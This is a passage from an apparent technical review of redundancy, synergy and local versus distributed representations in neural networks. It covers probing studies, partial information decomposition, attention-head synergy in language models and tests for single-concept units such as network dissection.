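| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the activation vectors that actually occur, which may lie on a curved surface within the layer's much larger space. In his doctoral thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), Doimo describes the units as splitting into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. Each group has 50 to 200 units, and the evidence concerns whole groups rather than matching pairs of units. Membership isn't fixed, since almost any random subset can serve as a group if it is large enough. The CIFAR-10 layer is large enough to contain about five such groups.

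This is good evidence that these layers tolerate damage, because the network lost most of the layer's units and had no chance to adapt. But the groups formed only when the network reached zero error on its training images and was trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. In the CIFAR-10 network, the groups were complete about 20 passes through the data after the training error reached zero. Without weight decay, the network did not form them, even though its last hidden layer was just as wide. Widening only that layer of a narrow network didn't reduce its errors.

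Doimo and colleagues found no groups of neurons equivalent to the full layer apart from independent noise in ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, even with a last hidden layer of 8,192 units. These networks still misclassified about 8% of their training images. The result is compatible with the diffused redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in a ResNet-50 a quarter as wide, because their test was much looser. They retrained their probes, used mostly easier tasks and accepted a 10% relative loss of accuracy.

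### Selected neurons in language models

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, studied two early language models, BERT and XLNet. They concatenated the output vectors of all 13 layers, counting the initial word vectors as a layer, which gave 9,984 neurons per model. Then they grouped neurons whose activations were correlated over about 44,000 tokens and kept one random neuron from each group. This removed 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet, but classifiers trained on the remaining neurons were as accurate on average as those trained on all of them.

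The removed neurons were mostly not duplicates. At the threshold that gave these figures, neurons could share a group with an average correlation of only about 0.3, which means that one neuron predicts about 9% of another's variance. Given the results on image networks, removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons might have worked nearly as well. With a much stricter threshold, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or neighboring layers. Some of that similarity probably comes from the way transformers add each layer's output to a running total.

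In a second experiment, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons for each task and looked for the smallest set that kept 97% of the full accuracy:

| Task | Neurons needed, BERT | Neurons needed, XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 290 | 280 |
| Dividing sentences into phrases | 750 | 660 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 30 | 70 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 10 | 20 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 320 | 400 |

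Even for the hardest of these tasks, more than 92% of the neurons went unused, and Dalvi and colleagues call these redundant for the task. They state that this includes irrelevant neurons, so a removable neuron, like a pruned weight, isn't necessarily a copy of another. The numbers for sentence tasks are low partly because the researchers had fine-tuned the models on each task, which encourages a model to put the answer in an easily readable form.

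Text embeddings are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. How many of their numbers can be removed without much loss varies by model. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) found that two models classified texts almost as well with the first eight numbers of each vector, or 0.2% of it, as with the whole vector. Another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when they kept the first 128 numbers, or 12.5%. Searching for relevant texts required more numbers than classification did. These tests kept the first numbers rather than a random subset. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites work by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly removing up to half the numbers did only minor harm.

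Some of the spare capacity may contain nothing useful. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) examines models that match images with captions. Removing certain "noise" directions from their vectors had no effect on the classification of ImageNet photographs, while removing the same number of random directions usually reduced accuracy, severely so in CLIP ViT-L/14. If the information had many copies spread evenly over the vector, it should not have mattered which directions were removed.

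### Probes limited to a few neurons

A probe on a whole layer can give every unit a small weight, so its accuracy shows little about how many units are needed to detect a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore trained sparse probes, which can use at most k neurons. They probed the feed-forward neurons of seven Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, such as parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations.

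Trying every set of k neurons is usually impossible. One of their methods started with a probe on many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, trained a new probe on them and repeated the process, reducing k from 256 to 1. They scored each probe by

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct and recall is the share of true cases it detects. A feature that one neuron can identify has a high F1 at k = 1. If the score is low at k = 1 and high at k = 10, the feature needs several neurons.

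In the early layers, the researchers found features that did need several neurons. Three neurons in Pythia-1B all responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, which makes them polysemantic. Their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other word combinations tested. This works if the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. Suppose each neuron outputs 1 for "social security" and for a hundred phrases that the other two don't respond to, and 0 otherwise. The sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for any other phrase, so a threshold of 2 identifies it. With overlapping combinations of neurons like this, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

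These early neurons fit the claim that representations are distributed well, since each phrase involves several neurons and each neuron responds to many phrases. In the middle layers, however, single neurons identified some broader features, such as whether a text was in French or contained Go code. Setting the French neuron to zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest, with almost no effect on other text. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words.

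A probe may need several neurons even without superposition. For example, detecting the feature "athlete" might require one neuron for each sport, with only one of them active at a time. When a probe needs only one neuron, other neurons may still carry the same information. If two neurons are copies of each other, a sparse probe gains almost nothing from the second and will leave it out. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again.

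Gurnee and colleagues also try to answer a criticism by Antverg and Belinkov (2022), who pointed out that probe accuracy mixes the choice of neurons with the quality of the classifier, so a strong classifier on badly chosen neurons can beat a weak one on well-chosen neurons. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues could find a provably best set of neurons for their probe, which removes part of the uncertainty about the choice of neurons.

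### When the probe does the learning

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from anything the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels.

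| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit. A linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with a hidden layer is nearly as accurate on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise, so its accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of the arbitrary labels. The control can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first).

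A probe on more units has more weights and can memorise more, so some of the accuracy lost with a smaller subset may reflect a weaker probe. The choice of control also matters. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike a real language task.

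Another check is to compare probes on trained and untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that used probes to predict the sentiment of a sentence from each layer of BERT. All the probes did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The activations of a network with random weights still carry information about the words in a sentence, so a probe can learn which patterns go with "awful" and "delightful".

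Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that width alone can have this effect. They generated inputs from two known numbers and fed them to small networks. In an untrained network, about 100 units were enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly. They then measured how much of the layer's variation a linear formula could predict from the two numbers. In networks with 1,024 units, it predicted 99% after training with weight decay, 78% after training without it and about 20% with no training. A linear probe can therefore read a feature from a layer even when most of the layer's activity has little to do with that feature, so a successful probe is weak support for the direction claim.

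Nanda and colleagues tested for diffused redundancy in 30 networks, all of them trained, so their results also don't show how much of the redundancy comes from training and how much from having a wide layer.

### Readable information that the network may not use

Even if the network has computed the information itself, later layers may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by removing a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measuring how the model's word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean the model used the property for its predictions.

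Deleting only the direction that a probe has found, as many researchers do, may not remove the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted this direction from a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was still 100% accurate, but the deletion reduced the model's own accuracy by close to a third. The information was still in the layer, but the model apparently depended on the deleted direction, much as the next layer in the example with s and t depended on unit 2.

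To remove a property more thoroughly, Jiang used the method of Elazar and colleagues, which deletes a probe's direction, trains another probe and repeats until no linear probe beats chance. The number of deletions roughly indicates how widely the information is available. One task was to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string was odd or even. In small models with 128 numbers per layer, probes often still beat chance after 100 deletions. In larger models with 768 numbers per layer, 256 deletions brought the probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases.

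On the odd-or-even task, these deletions removed 71% of the language model Pythia-160M's advantage over chance. Mamba-130M, which has a different architecture, lost 89%. Deleting 256 random directions removed only 2.4% and 1.3%, respectively. The readable information was therefore useful to these models, although deleting a single direction had almost no effect on their accuracy. This looks like redundancy that protects a network, but the results varied a lot between training runs. In one run of a small Mamba model, 23 deletions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but the model still solved the task. It may have used the same information in a form that no linear probe can read.

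## Measuring redundancy and synergy with information theory

A linear probe can miss information that a layer holds in a more complicated form, and a more powerful probe can memorise labels that the network never computed. Mutual information, which Amjad and colleagues used to rank units, doesn't depend on the choice of probe. For an activation X and a target Y, such as the class of an image, it is

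I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains after observing X. For ten equally common digits, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A unit that is active only for even digits leaves five candidates and 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit.

X can also be the joint activity of several units, but the total information they carry doesn't show whether they repeat or complement one another. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to send a message in two letters. The sender can write the whole message in both letters, or put the encrypted message in one and the key in the other. The two letters together convey the same amount of information either way, but if one is lost, the recipient can read the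 message only if it was written in both.

### Dividing the information between two units

Williams and Beer introduced partial information decomposition in 2010 to separate such cases. It divides what two units provide about a target into redundant information R, which either unit provides alone; unique information U₁ and U₂, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information S, which requires both. Three equations link these parts to ordinary mutual information:

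I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U₂ + S, the information lost when unit 2 is removed. This loss includes the synergistic information but not the redundant information, which is still available from unit 1.

Suppose the target is a bit that is 0 or 1 equally often. In the first case below, both units copy the target. In the second, as in the earlier example of synergy, the target is 1 when exactly one of the two units is active, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR).

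| Case | Unit 1 alone | Unit 2 alone | Both units | R | U₁ and U₂ | S | Lost with unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| XOR | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |

If unit 2 is lost in the copy case, unit 1 still gives the answer. In the XOR case, unit 1 alone carries no information about the answer, even though it works exactly as before.

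### Three equations with four unknowns

The equations settle these two cases because none of the parts can be negative. Usually they leave the answer open, since there are four unknowns. They fix only the difference between synergy and redundancy:

S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y)

Suppose a network has to distinguish four equally common classes: cat, horse, car and truck. Unit 1 is active for the two animals, and unit 2 is active for the two smaller things, the cat and the car. Each unit provides 1 bit of information about the class and together they provide 2 bits, so synergy equals redundancy (S = R). One solution gives each unit 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. Another has 1 bit of redundancy, 1 bit of synergy and no unique information. Every mixture of the two also satisfies the equations.

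To choose a solution, one has to define redundancy separately. Williams and Beer's own definition is

R = Σ p(y) × min(I(Y = y; X₁), I(Y = y; X₂))

where I(Y = y; X) is the information X provides about one particular class y. In the example, either unit raises the probability of the right class from 1/4 to 1/2, which is worth 1 bit, so the formula gives 1 bit of redundancy. Yet the units are independent, and one concerns animals while the other concerns size. The formula compares how much the units provide without checking whether they provide the same thing.

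Critics raised this objection soon after 2010, and researchers have proposed at least 19 approaches since. Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on which is best. Some properties that people want from a measure of redundancy are incompatible, so no definition can have them all. But the loss from removing a unit does not depend on the definition. In the example, removing unit 2 loses 1 bit under every solution.

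### Specialisation during training

Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, tracked these quantities during training. They trained 100 restricted Boltzmann machines, each with 20 hidden units, on handwritten digits. The hidden units in these networks switch on or off at random, with probabilities that depend on the input. At intervals, the researchers sampled pairs of hidden units and used Williams and Beer's definition to decompose each pair's information about the digit.

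Most of the information in a pair of units was redundant early in training and unique later, while synergy grew slowly throughout. Tax and colleagues interpret this change as specialisation. The mutual information between units rose and then fell almost to zero, and about half the units lost information about the digit even as the network became more accurate. Two newer definitions of redundancy gave qualitatively similar results.

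The researchers also compared trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden units. As the networks grew, the error rate fell from about 20% to about 5%, but the average unit had less information about the digit. Synergy peaked in larger networks when the researchers examined larger groups of units. Both results suggest that bigger networks spread information more widely, as the distribution claim predicts.

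A layer can be redundant even when its average pair of units looks specialised. Suppose 20 units form ten pairs of exact copies, and each pair responds to something different. Only one in 19 randomly drawn pairs would be copies, so the average pair would look specialised, but the layer could lose any single unit without losing information.

### How many units hold a piece of information

Studying a whole layer at once is difficult because the number of parts in the decomposition grows from four for two units to 18 for three, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. A full analysis is therefore practical only up to about five units.

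The other problem is that ordinary activations have many decimal places. Almost every image produces a slightly different set of values, so a layer's exact activations identify the image, and therefore its label, even before training. Early studies sorted the values into bins to get a more useful number, but the next layer receives the exact values, so the result isn't the mutual information of the actual network. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) extends one definition of redundancy to continuous values, but even with a better estimate, exact activations still identify the image.

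Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, avoided both problems by building unusual networks. Each unit could output only four or eight different values, in training as well as in the analysis, and the layers they studied in full had five units. They measured representational complexity,

C = Σ Π × m / I(X; Y)

where Π is the size of one part of the information, m is the smallest number of units that provides it, X is the whole layer and the sum runs over all the parts. If single units provide everything, C is 1. If every part requires all n units, C is n.

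A local code with one unit for each of four classes has a complexity of 1. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate a complexity of 1.67 for four on-off units whose 16 patterns represent 16 classes. This figure depends on their definition of redundancy. Each unit provides one independent bit, so a definition that finds no redundancy between independent bits could give 1 for this code too.

In networks trained on handwritten digits, complexity fell during training and from each five-unit layer to the next. In the last layers of a network for CIFAR-10, it ended close to 1, which is the complexity of an output layer with one unit per class. The output layer's complexity may not fully explain these low values, because when the researchers gave the digit network a binary output code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers still fell below that value.

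The trend is less clear with other measures. One that doesn't use partial information decomposition fell only early in training, stayed higher, and did not decrease from layer to layer. The results also cover only information about the class, so they don't show how these layers represent features such as wheels or fur.

For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues warn against analysing a small sample of units. Suppose units 1 and 2 give the answer only through XOR, while unit 3 gives it on its own. Analysing only the first two would show pure synergy and wrongly suggest that the layer needs both. A sample of two would also miss any information that requires three units. Merging units into groups is safer. If each group has d units, the true complexity lies between the value for the groups and d times that value. For example, if the value for pairs is 1.2, the true complexity is between 1.2 and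 2.4.

### Redundancy and vulnerability layer by layer

A complexity of 1 means that single units provide all the information, but there may be one such unit for each piece of it or ten. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, distinguish these cases with two averages that need no definition of redundancy:

redundancy = Σ I(Xᵢ; Y) / I(X; Y)

vulnerability = Σ (I(X; Y) − I(X without Xᵢ; Y)) / I(X; Y)

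Redundancy is the number of units that can each provide a typical piece of information alone. Vulnerability is the number of units whose individual loss would destroy it. For a layer of n units, the two averages require only 2n + 1 values of mutual information. These are the results for three units:

| How the units provide the answer | Redundancy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a copy | 3 | 0 |
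| Only one has it | 1 | 1 |
| XOR of all three | 0 | 3 |
| Any two together, but none alone | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that information can survive the loss of any one unit even when no single unit provides it, so low redundancy in this sense doesn't imply fragility.

Gutknecht and colleagues trained ten networks to classify digits. The networks were similar to those of Ehrlich and colleagues and had three successive layers of five units each. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer of every network. By the end of training, the first of these layers had less redundancy and more vulnerability than the two deeper ones. Which of the two deeper layers had more redundancy varied from network to network.

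To test whether vulnerability predicts a drop in accuracy, the researchers fixed each unit at zero in turn and measured the drop on new images. Across the three layers, the Spearman correlation between a unit's contribution to vulnerability and the drop in accuracy was 0.72. Within single layers it ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Simpler measures of importance, such as the size of a unit's weights, mostly failed to predict the drop consistently.

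Removing one unit reduced accuracy by an average of 2.8% to 16.9%, depending on the layer. Each of these layers has only five units, so this is a harsh test of the claim that networks tolerate damage. Vulnerability can underestimate the damage because it measures what an ideal decoder could still recover from the remaining units, while the network has to keep using its old weights.

Because the calculation takes little compute, Gutknecht and colleagues could also apply it to layers with up to 2,048 activations, in an autoencoder that compressed and reconstructed pictures of faces. With 128 units in the narrowest layer, vulnerability was about zero in every layer throughout training. This is not strong evidence that the network learned redundancy, because the target was the identity of the input picture, and telling about 13,000 pictures apart takes less than 14 bits. A layer with hundreds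 of activations can probably spare any one of them, whether or not it has been trained. When the narrowest layer had only 12 to 20 units, wider versions had more redundancy and less vulnerability, which again suggests that tolerance of damage depends on spare capacity.

The averages can also hide synergy and redundancy in the same layer. Suppose the target consists of two bits, one given by the XOR of units 1 and 2 and the other copied in both unit 3 and unit 4. Both averages are then 1, as they would be if each bit were encoded by its own unit. But removing unit 1 destroys the first bit, while removing unit 3 loses no information because unit 4 holds the same bit.

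### Synergy and learning several tasks

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, investigated what makes a network synergistic. They first trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units either to copy one of two input bits or to compute their XOR. They averaged each unit's synergy over all its pairings within the layer. Removing units from most to least synergistic did more damage than removing them in the reverse order, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout increased redundancy in both kinds of network.

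They then trained networks with a simple memory on pairs of decision tasks. In each task, the network chose the stronger of two signals, which arrived through one of two input channels. Some networks were trained on both tasks together, and others on one after the other. When the two tasks used different channels, training on them together led to higher accuracy and more synergy, while networks trained in sequence partly forgot the first task. When both tasks used the same channel, the order of training made little difference. Among the networks trained on both tasks together, those using two channels had more synergy than those using one.

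Another experiment suggests that synergy increases when a network has to combine more sources of information, not simply when it learns more tasks. Simulated agents learned to find a reward whose position depended on the XOR of two objects. Their synergy rose when the next task added a third object, even though they never fully mastered that task. It did not rise when the next task only required them to walk further.

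Proca and colleagues also suggest that a very small network may become synergistic because its capacity is limited and units can encode more in combination than separately. Larger networks might not have this constraint. The removal results also have an alternative explanation, since Gutknecht and colleagues point out that a unit can have high average synergy with its partners while other units in the layer preserve the same information.

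### Attention heads across the depth of a language model

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied these ideas to language models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. Each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to imagining life under water. The researchers recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token. In DeepSeek's model, they used experts, which are blocks that the model switches on only for some tokens, instead of attention heads.

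For each pair of heads, the researchers measured how well the heads' two values at one token predicted their two values at the next, rather than a label or the next word. They counted information as synergistic if it required both heads at both tokens, and as redundant if each head alone provided it at both tokens. They averaged the results over all of a head's pairings, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

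In all the models, heads in the middle layers ranked most synergistic, and heads near the input and output ranked most redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the human brain, where earlier work found more synergy in regions that combine information than in sensory and motor regions. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

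The ranking shows the order of the heads but not the size of the differences between them. The researchers also rescaled each model's results to run from 0 to 1, so a small difference between layers could look as large as a big one. The length of an output vector is also a crude summary because it leaves out direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5 but would affect the residual stream differently. Two heads can therefore look redundant because they are strongly active at the same tokens, even if they contribute unrelated information.

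The definition of redundancy adds to this uncertainty. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give Williams and Beer's formula, but Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe the same study as using a simpler definition, the smaller of the two units' mutual information with the target. Both formulas give 1 bit of redundancy to the independent animal and size units in the earlier example, so both can overstate redundancy. When they do, they overstate synergy by the same amount, because the equations fix the difference between synergy and redundancy.

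Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tested whether the ranking predicts the effect of damaging heads or experts. Removing them in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. On a set of competition maths problems, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy much more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads reduced accuracy the least. This would be expected if redundant heads can substitute for one another.

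However, the most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so the experiment also compares middle layers with early and late ones. The middle layers might matter more for mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would separate the two explanations.

The same problem affects the training experiment, in which the researchers updated only half the heads in a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half improved maths accuracy by about 1.4 standard deviations more than updating a random half, and by about 5 more than updating the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference. Each condition had only five runs, all with one model. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest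 that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, but they did not test this directly.

Riedl and Rosas build on this work to argue that researchers should call a system's behavior emergent only if its parts have synergistic information about the outcome. They also use it to argue that middle layers sometimes seem dispensable because many benchmarks don't require a model to combine separate facts, and so don't reveal the damage from removing those layers. This could help explain why Gromov and colleagues found that removing layers affected performance on mathematics but not on general knowledge, although small errors accumulating over many steps would have a similar effect.

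They also predict that a network will shift from redundancy to synergy when it suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data. Gutknecht and colleagues' digit classifiers became more redundant as they learned, so any such shift probably does not occur in every task. It is more plausible in tasks where the answer depends on a combination of inputs, as in XOR.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the evidence from language models covers only pairs of heads. A model with 1,000 heads has about 500,000 pairs but 166 million triples, and measuring a pair doesn't show whether a third head has the same information. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) examines triples in early layers of three models, including GPT-2 and BERT, using a different measure based on game theory. All the triples tested were redundant, which agrees with the pairwise results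 for early layers. But in one model's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had the same mutual information, 6.215. This is the natural logarithm of 500, which a simple estimate from 500 samples would give for any two heads, even unrelated ones, if no reading repeated. The uniform redundancy may therefore be an artefact of the estimate.

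## Searching for single neurons that stand for one concept

A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that fires only for a person's grandmother. The term dates from around 1969 and began mostly as a joke, but it came to stand for the most extreme kind of local representation. If every concept were distributed across many units, trained networks would contain no units of this kind. The number that researchers find depends heavily on the test they use. Some count a unit if the inputs that activate it most strongly have something in common, while others require it to separate one class from all others without error.

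### Naming units from their strongest responses

*Representation Learning* cites *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) as evidence for distributed representations. The study compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained to classify ImageNet's objects and the other to classify 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most and isolated the regions that activated it. They then paid online workers to name what the regions had in common and mark any that didn't fit. A unit's precision was the share of its regions that fit.

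About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Units in early layers mostly responded to colors and simple lines, while later layers had more units that responded to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the object network, although it was trained without object labels.

Objects are useful for recognising scenes. When Zhou and colleagues removed as much of a bedroom picture as they could without changing the network's answer, the bed remained in 87% of cases and the wall in only 28%. They describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, because different scenes share the same objects. On this view, the network represents a bedroom as a pattern over several units, while the bed may have its own unit, as with the cat and its fur in the textbook example.

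The 60% figure comes from a lenient test. Workers could choose any theme, a unit could pass even if almost a quarter of the images didn't fit the theme, and nobody checked the unit's weaker responses.

### Network dissection and random rotations

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the workers' judgement with a calculation in *Network Dissection*. They used about 60,000 images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colors. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and treated those positions as the unit's map. They then compared the map with the marked pixels for each concept:

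IoU = pixels in both / pixels in either

IoU stands for intersection over union, with both totaled over all the images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's map and the regions marked "lamp" each cover 1,000 pixels out of 200,000. The unit reaches the threshold if they share 77 pixels, since 77 / (1,000 + 1,000 − 77) = 0.04. That is far more than the overlap of about five pixels expected by chance, but 92% of the unit's map can still lie outside lamps. A much higher threshold would rule out common concepts. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, a unit active at 0.5% of positions can score at most 0.05, even if it never responds to anything else.

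Many units in the later layers of image networks pass this test. Bau and colleagues also checked whether units match concepts better than other directions in the same space do. They rotated a layer's activation vectors at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all the units. Rotation preserves the distances between vectors and can be undone, so it loses no information, and a next layer with suitably rotated weights would produce exactly the same output. Yet the rotated axes matched far fewer concepts than the original units did.

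If training gave single units no special role, random mixtures of units should match concepts as often as single units do. The result therefore counts against the distribution claim, as did the comparison with random directions in the ablation study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. Single units may be special because the network applies a function, such as replacing negative values with zero, to each unit separately, so the units' axes are not interchangeable with other directions.

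Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked at the images with the highest values along random directions in activation space and found that these images had as much in common as the images that most activated single units. They concluded that the space as a whole, not the individual units, contains the meaning.

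The two results are compatible, because a direction that mixes concepts can seem to represent only one when judged by its strongest responses. Suppose unit 1 responds only to dogs and unit 2 only to cars, and both reach activations of 20. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strongest dog image scores 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the strongest car image scores 0.8 × 20 = 16. If 60 car images score above 12, the top 60 images all show cars, and the direction looks like a car detector even though it also responds strongly to dogs. Network dissection is less prone to this error because it counts every position above the threshold.

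The rotation test compares units only with random directions. Units can match concepts better than random directions do and still match them less well than directions chosen for that purpose.

### Localist units in small networks

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues use a much stricter standard, calling a unit localist for a class only if every member of the class activates it more than any non-member does. In studies from 2014 and 2016, they found many such units, each for one letter or word, in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The units appeared when the networks had to remember several words at once, but not when the networks learned words one at a time.

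Bowers and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of representing several things at once with distributed patterns. In the four-unit code from 1986, a rose is (+1, −1, −1, +1) and a steak is (−1, +1, −1, +1). Adding them gives (0, 0, −2, +2). But the patterns (+1, +1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1, +1) have the same sum, so the total isn't enough to identify which two things are present. With one unit per thing, a rose and a steak add up to (1, 1, 0, 0), and no other pair gives that total.

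Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found localist units even in networks that classified one input at a time and did not have to remember several things. Each input was a string of 500 bits from one of ten classes. Members of a class shared a block of 50 ones, and the other bits were random. The researchers also counted a unit as localist if its activation was lower for every member of a class than for every non-member.

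Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden units were localist. More appeared when each class had fewer examples, and almost none appeared when the output layer had one unit per class. The number also fell when the researchers randomly switched off bits in the shared block, reaching zero once about 40% were off. Localist units therefore seem to appear when one simple feature identifies a class and the output layer doesn't already have a unit for each class. Ordinary image classifiers have one output unit per class, so Gale and colleagues expect few localist units in the layer just before the output layer.

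Dropout had little effect at the usual rates. The average network had 18 localist units without it, 16 when dropout removed 20% of hidden units, and 21 when it removed 50%. At 90%, a rate hardly anyone uses, the average rose to 74, or about seven units for each class. This looks like the duplication that the dropout claim predicts.

### How one unit can pass one test and fail another

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a large image network, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. None of the units met the strict standard for being localist. Yet 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in the last of these layers had a class selectivity above 0.9.

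One unit, number 1199 in the first fully connected layer, shows how the measures can disagree. It responds most to Monarch butterflies:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of Monarchs among the 60 most active images | 0.98 |
| Class selectivity | Mean activation for Monarchs compared with the mean for all other images | 0.92 |
| Informedness | Share of Monarchs above the best threshold, minus the share of other images above it | 0.82 |
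| Recall | Share of all Monarchs that are among the 60 most active images | 0.05 |

Of the 60 images that activate the unit most, 59 are Monarchs, a precision of 59/60. But there are 1,241 Monarchs in all, so the recall is only 59/1,241. The unit's mean activation is 39.2 for Monarchs, and its selectivity of 0.92 implies a mean of about 1.6 for other images, most of which don't activate it at all. Since 72 Monarchs don't activate it either, the unit can't be localist.

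Even with an informedness of 0.82, most of the images above the threshold can also be something other than Monarchs. A threshold that 90% of Monarchs and 8% of the other images exceed has this score. That amounts to 1,117 Monarchs and about 57,600 other images, so about 98% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report more than 99%, which is slightly more than their other figures allow, but by either figure nearly all the images above the threshold are not Monarchs.

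The unit is still informative, because in this example an image that activates it above the threshold is about 11 times as likely to be a Monarch as an image chosen at random. The network can identify the butterfly by combining this evidence with evidence from other units, as in a distributed code.

No unit in the study was more than a partial detector. The researchers measured the percentage of a class's images that activated a unit more strongly than any image from another class did. The highest was 8%, for another Monarch unit. They also examined the units that network dissection had ranked highest for buses in three other networks, and none reached a precision of 0.75.

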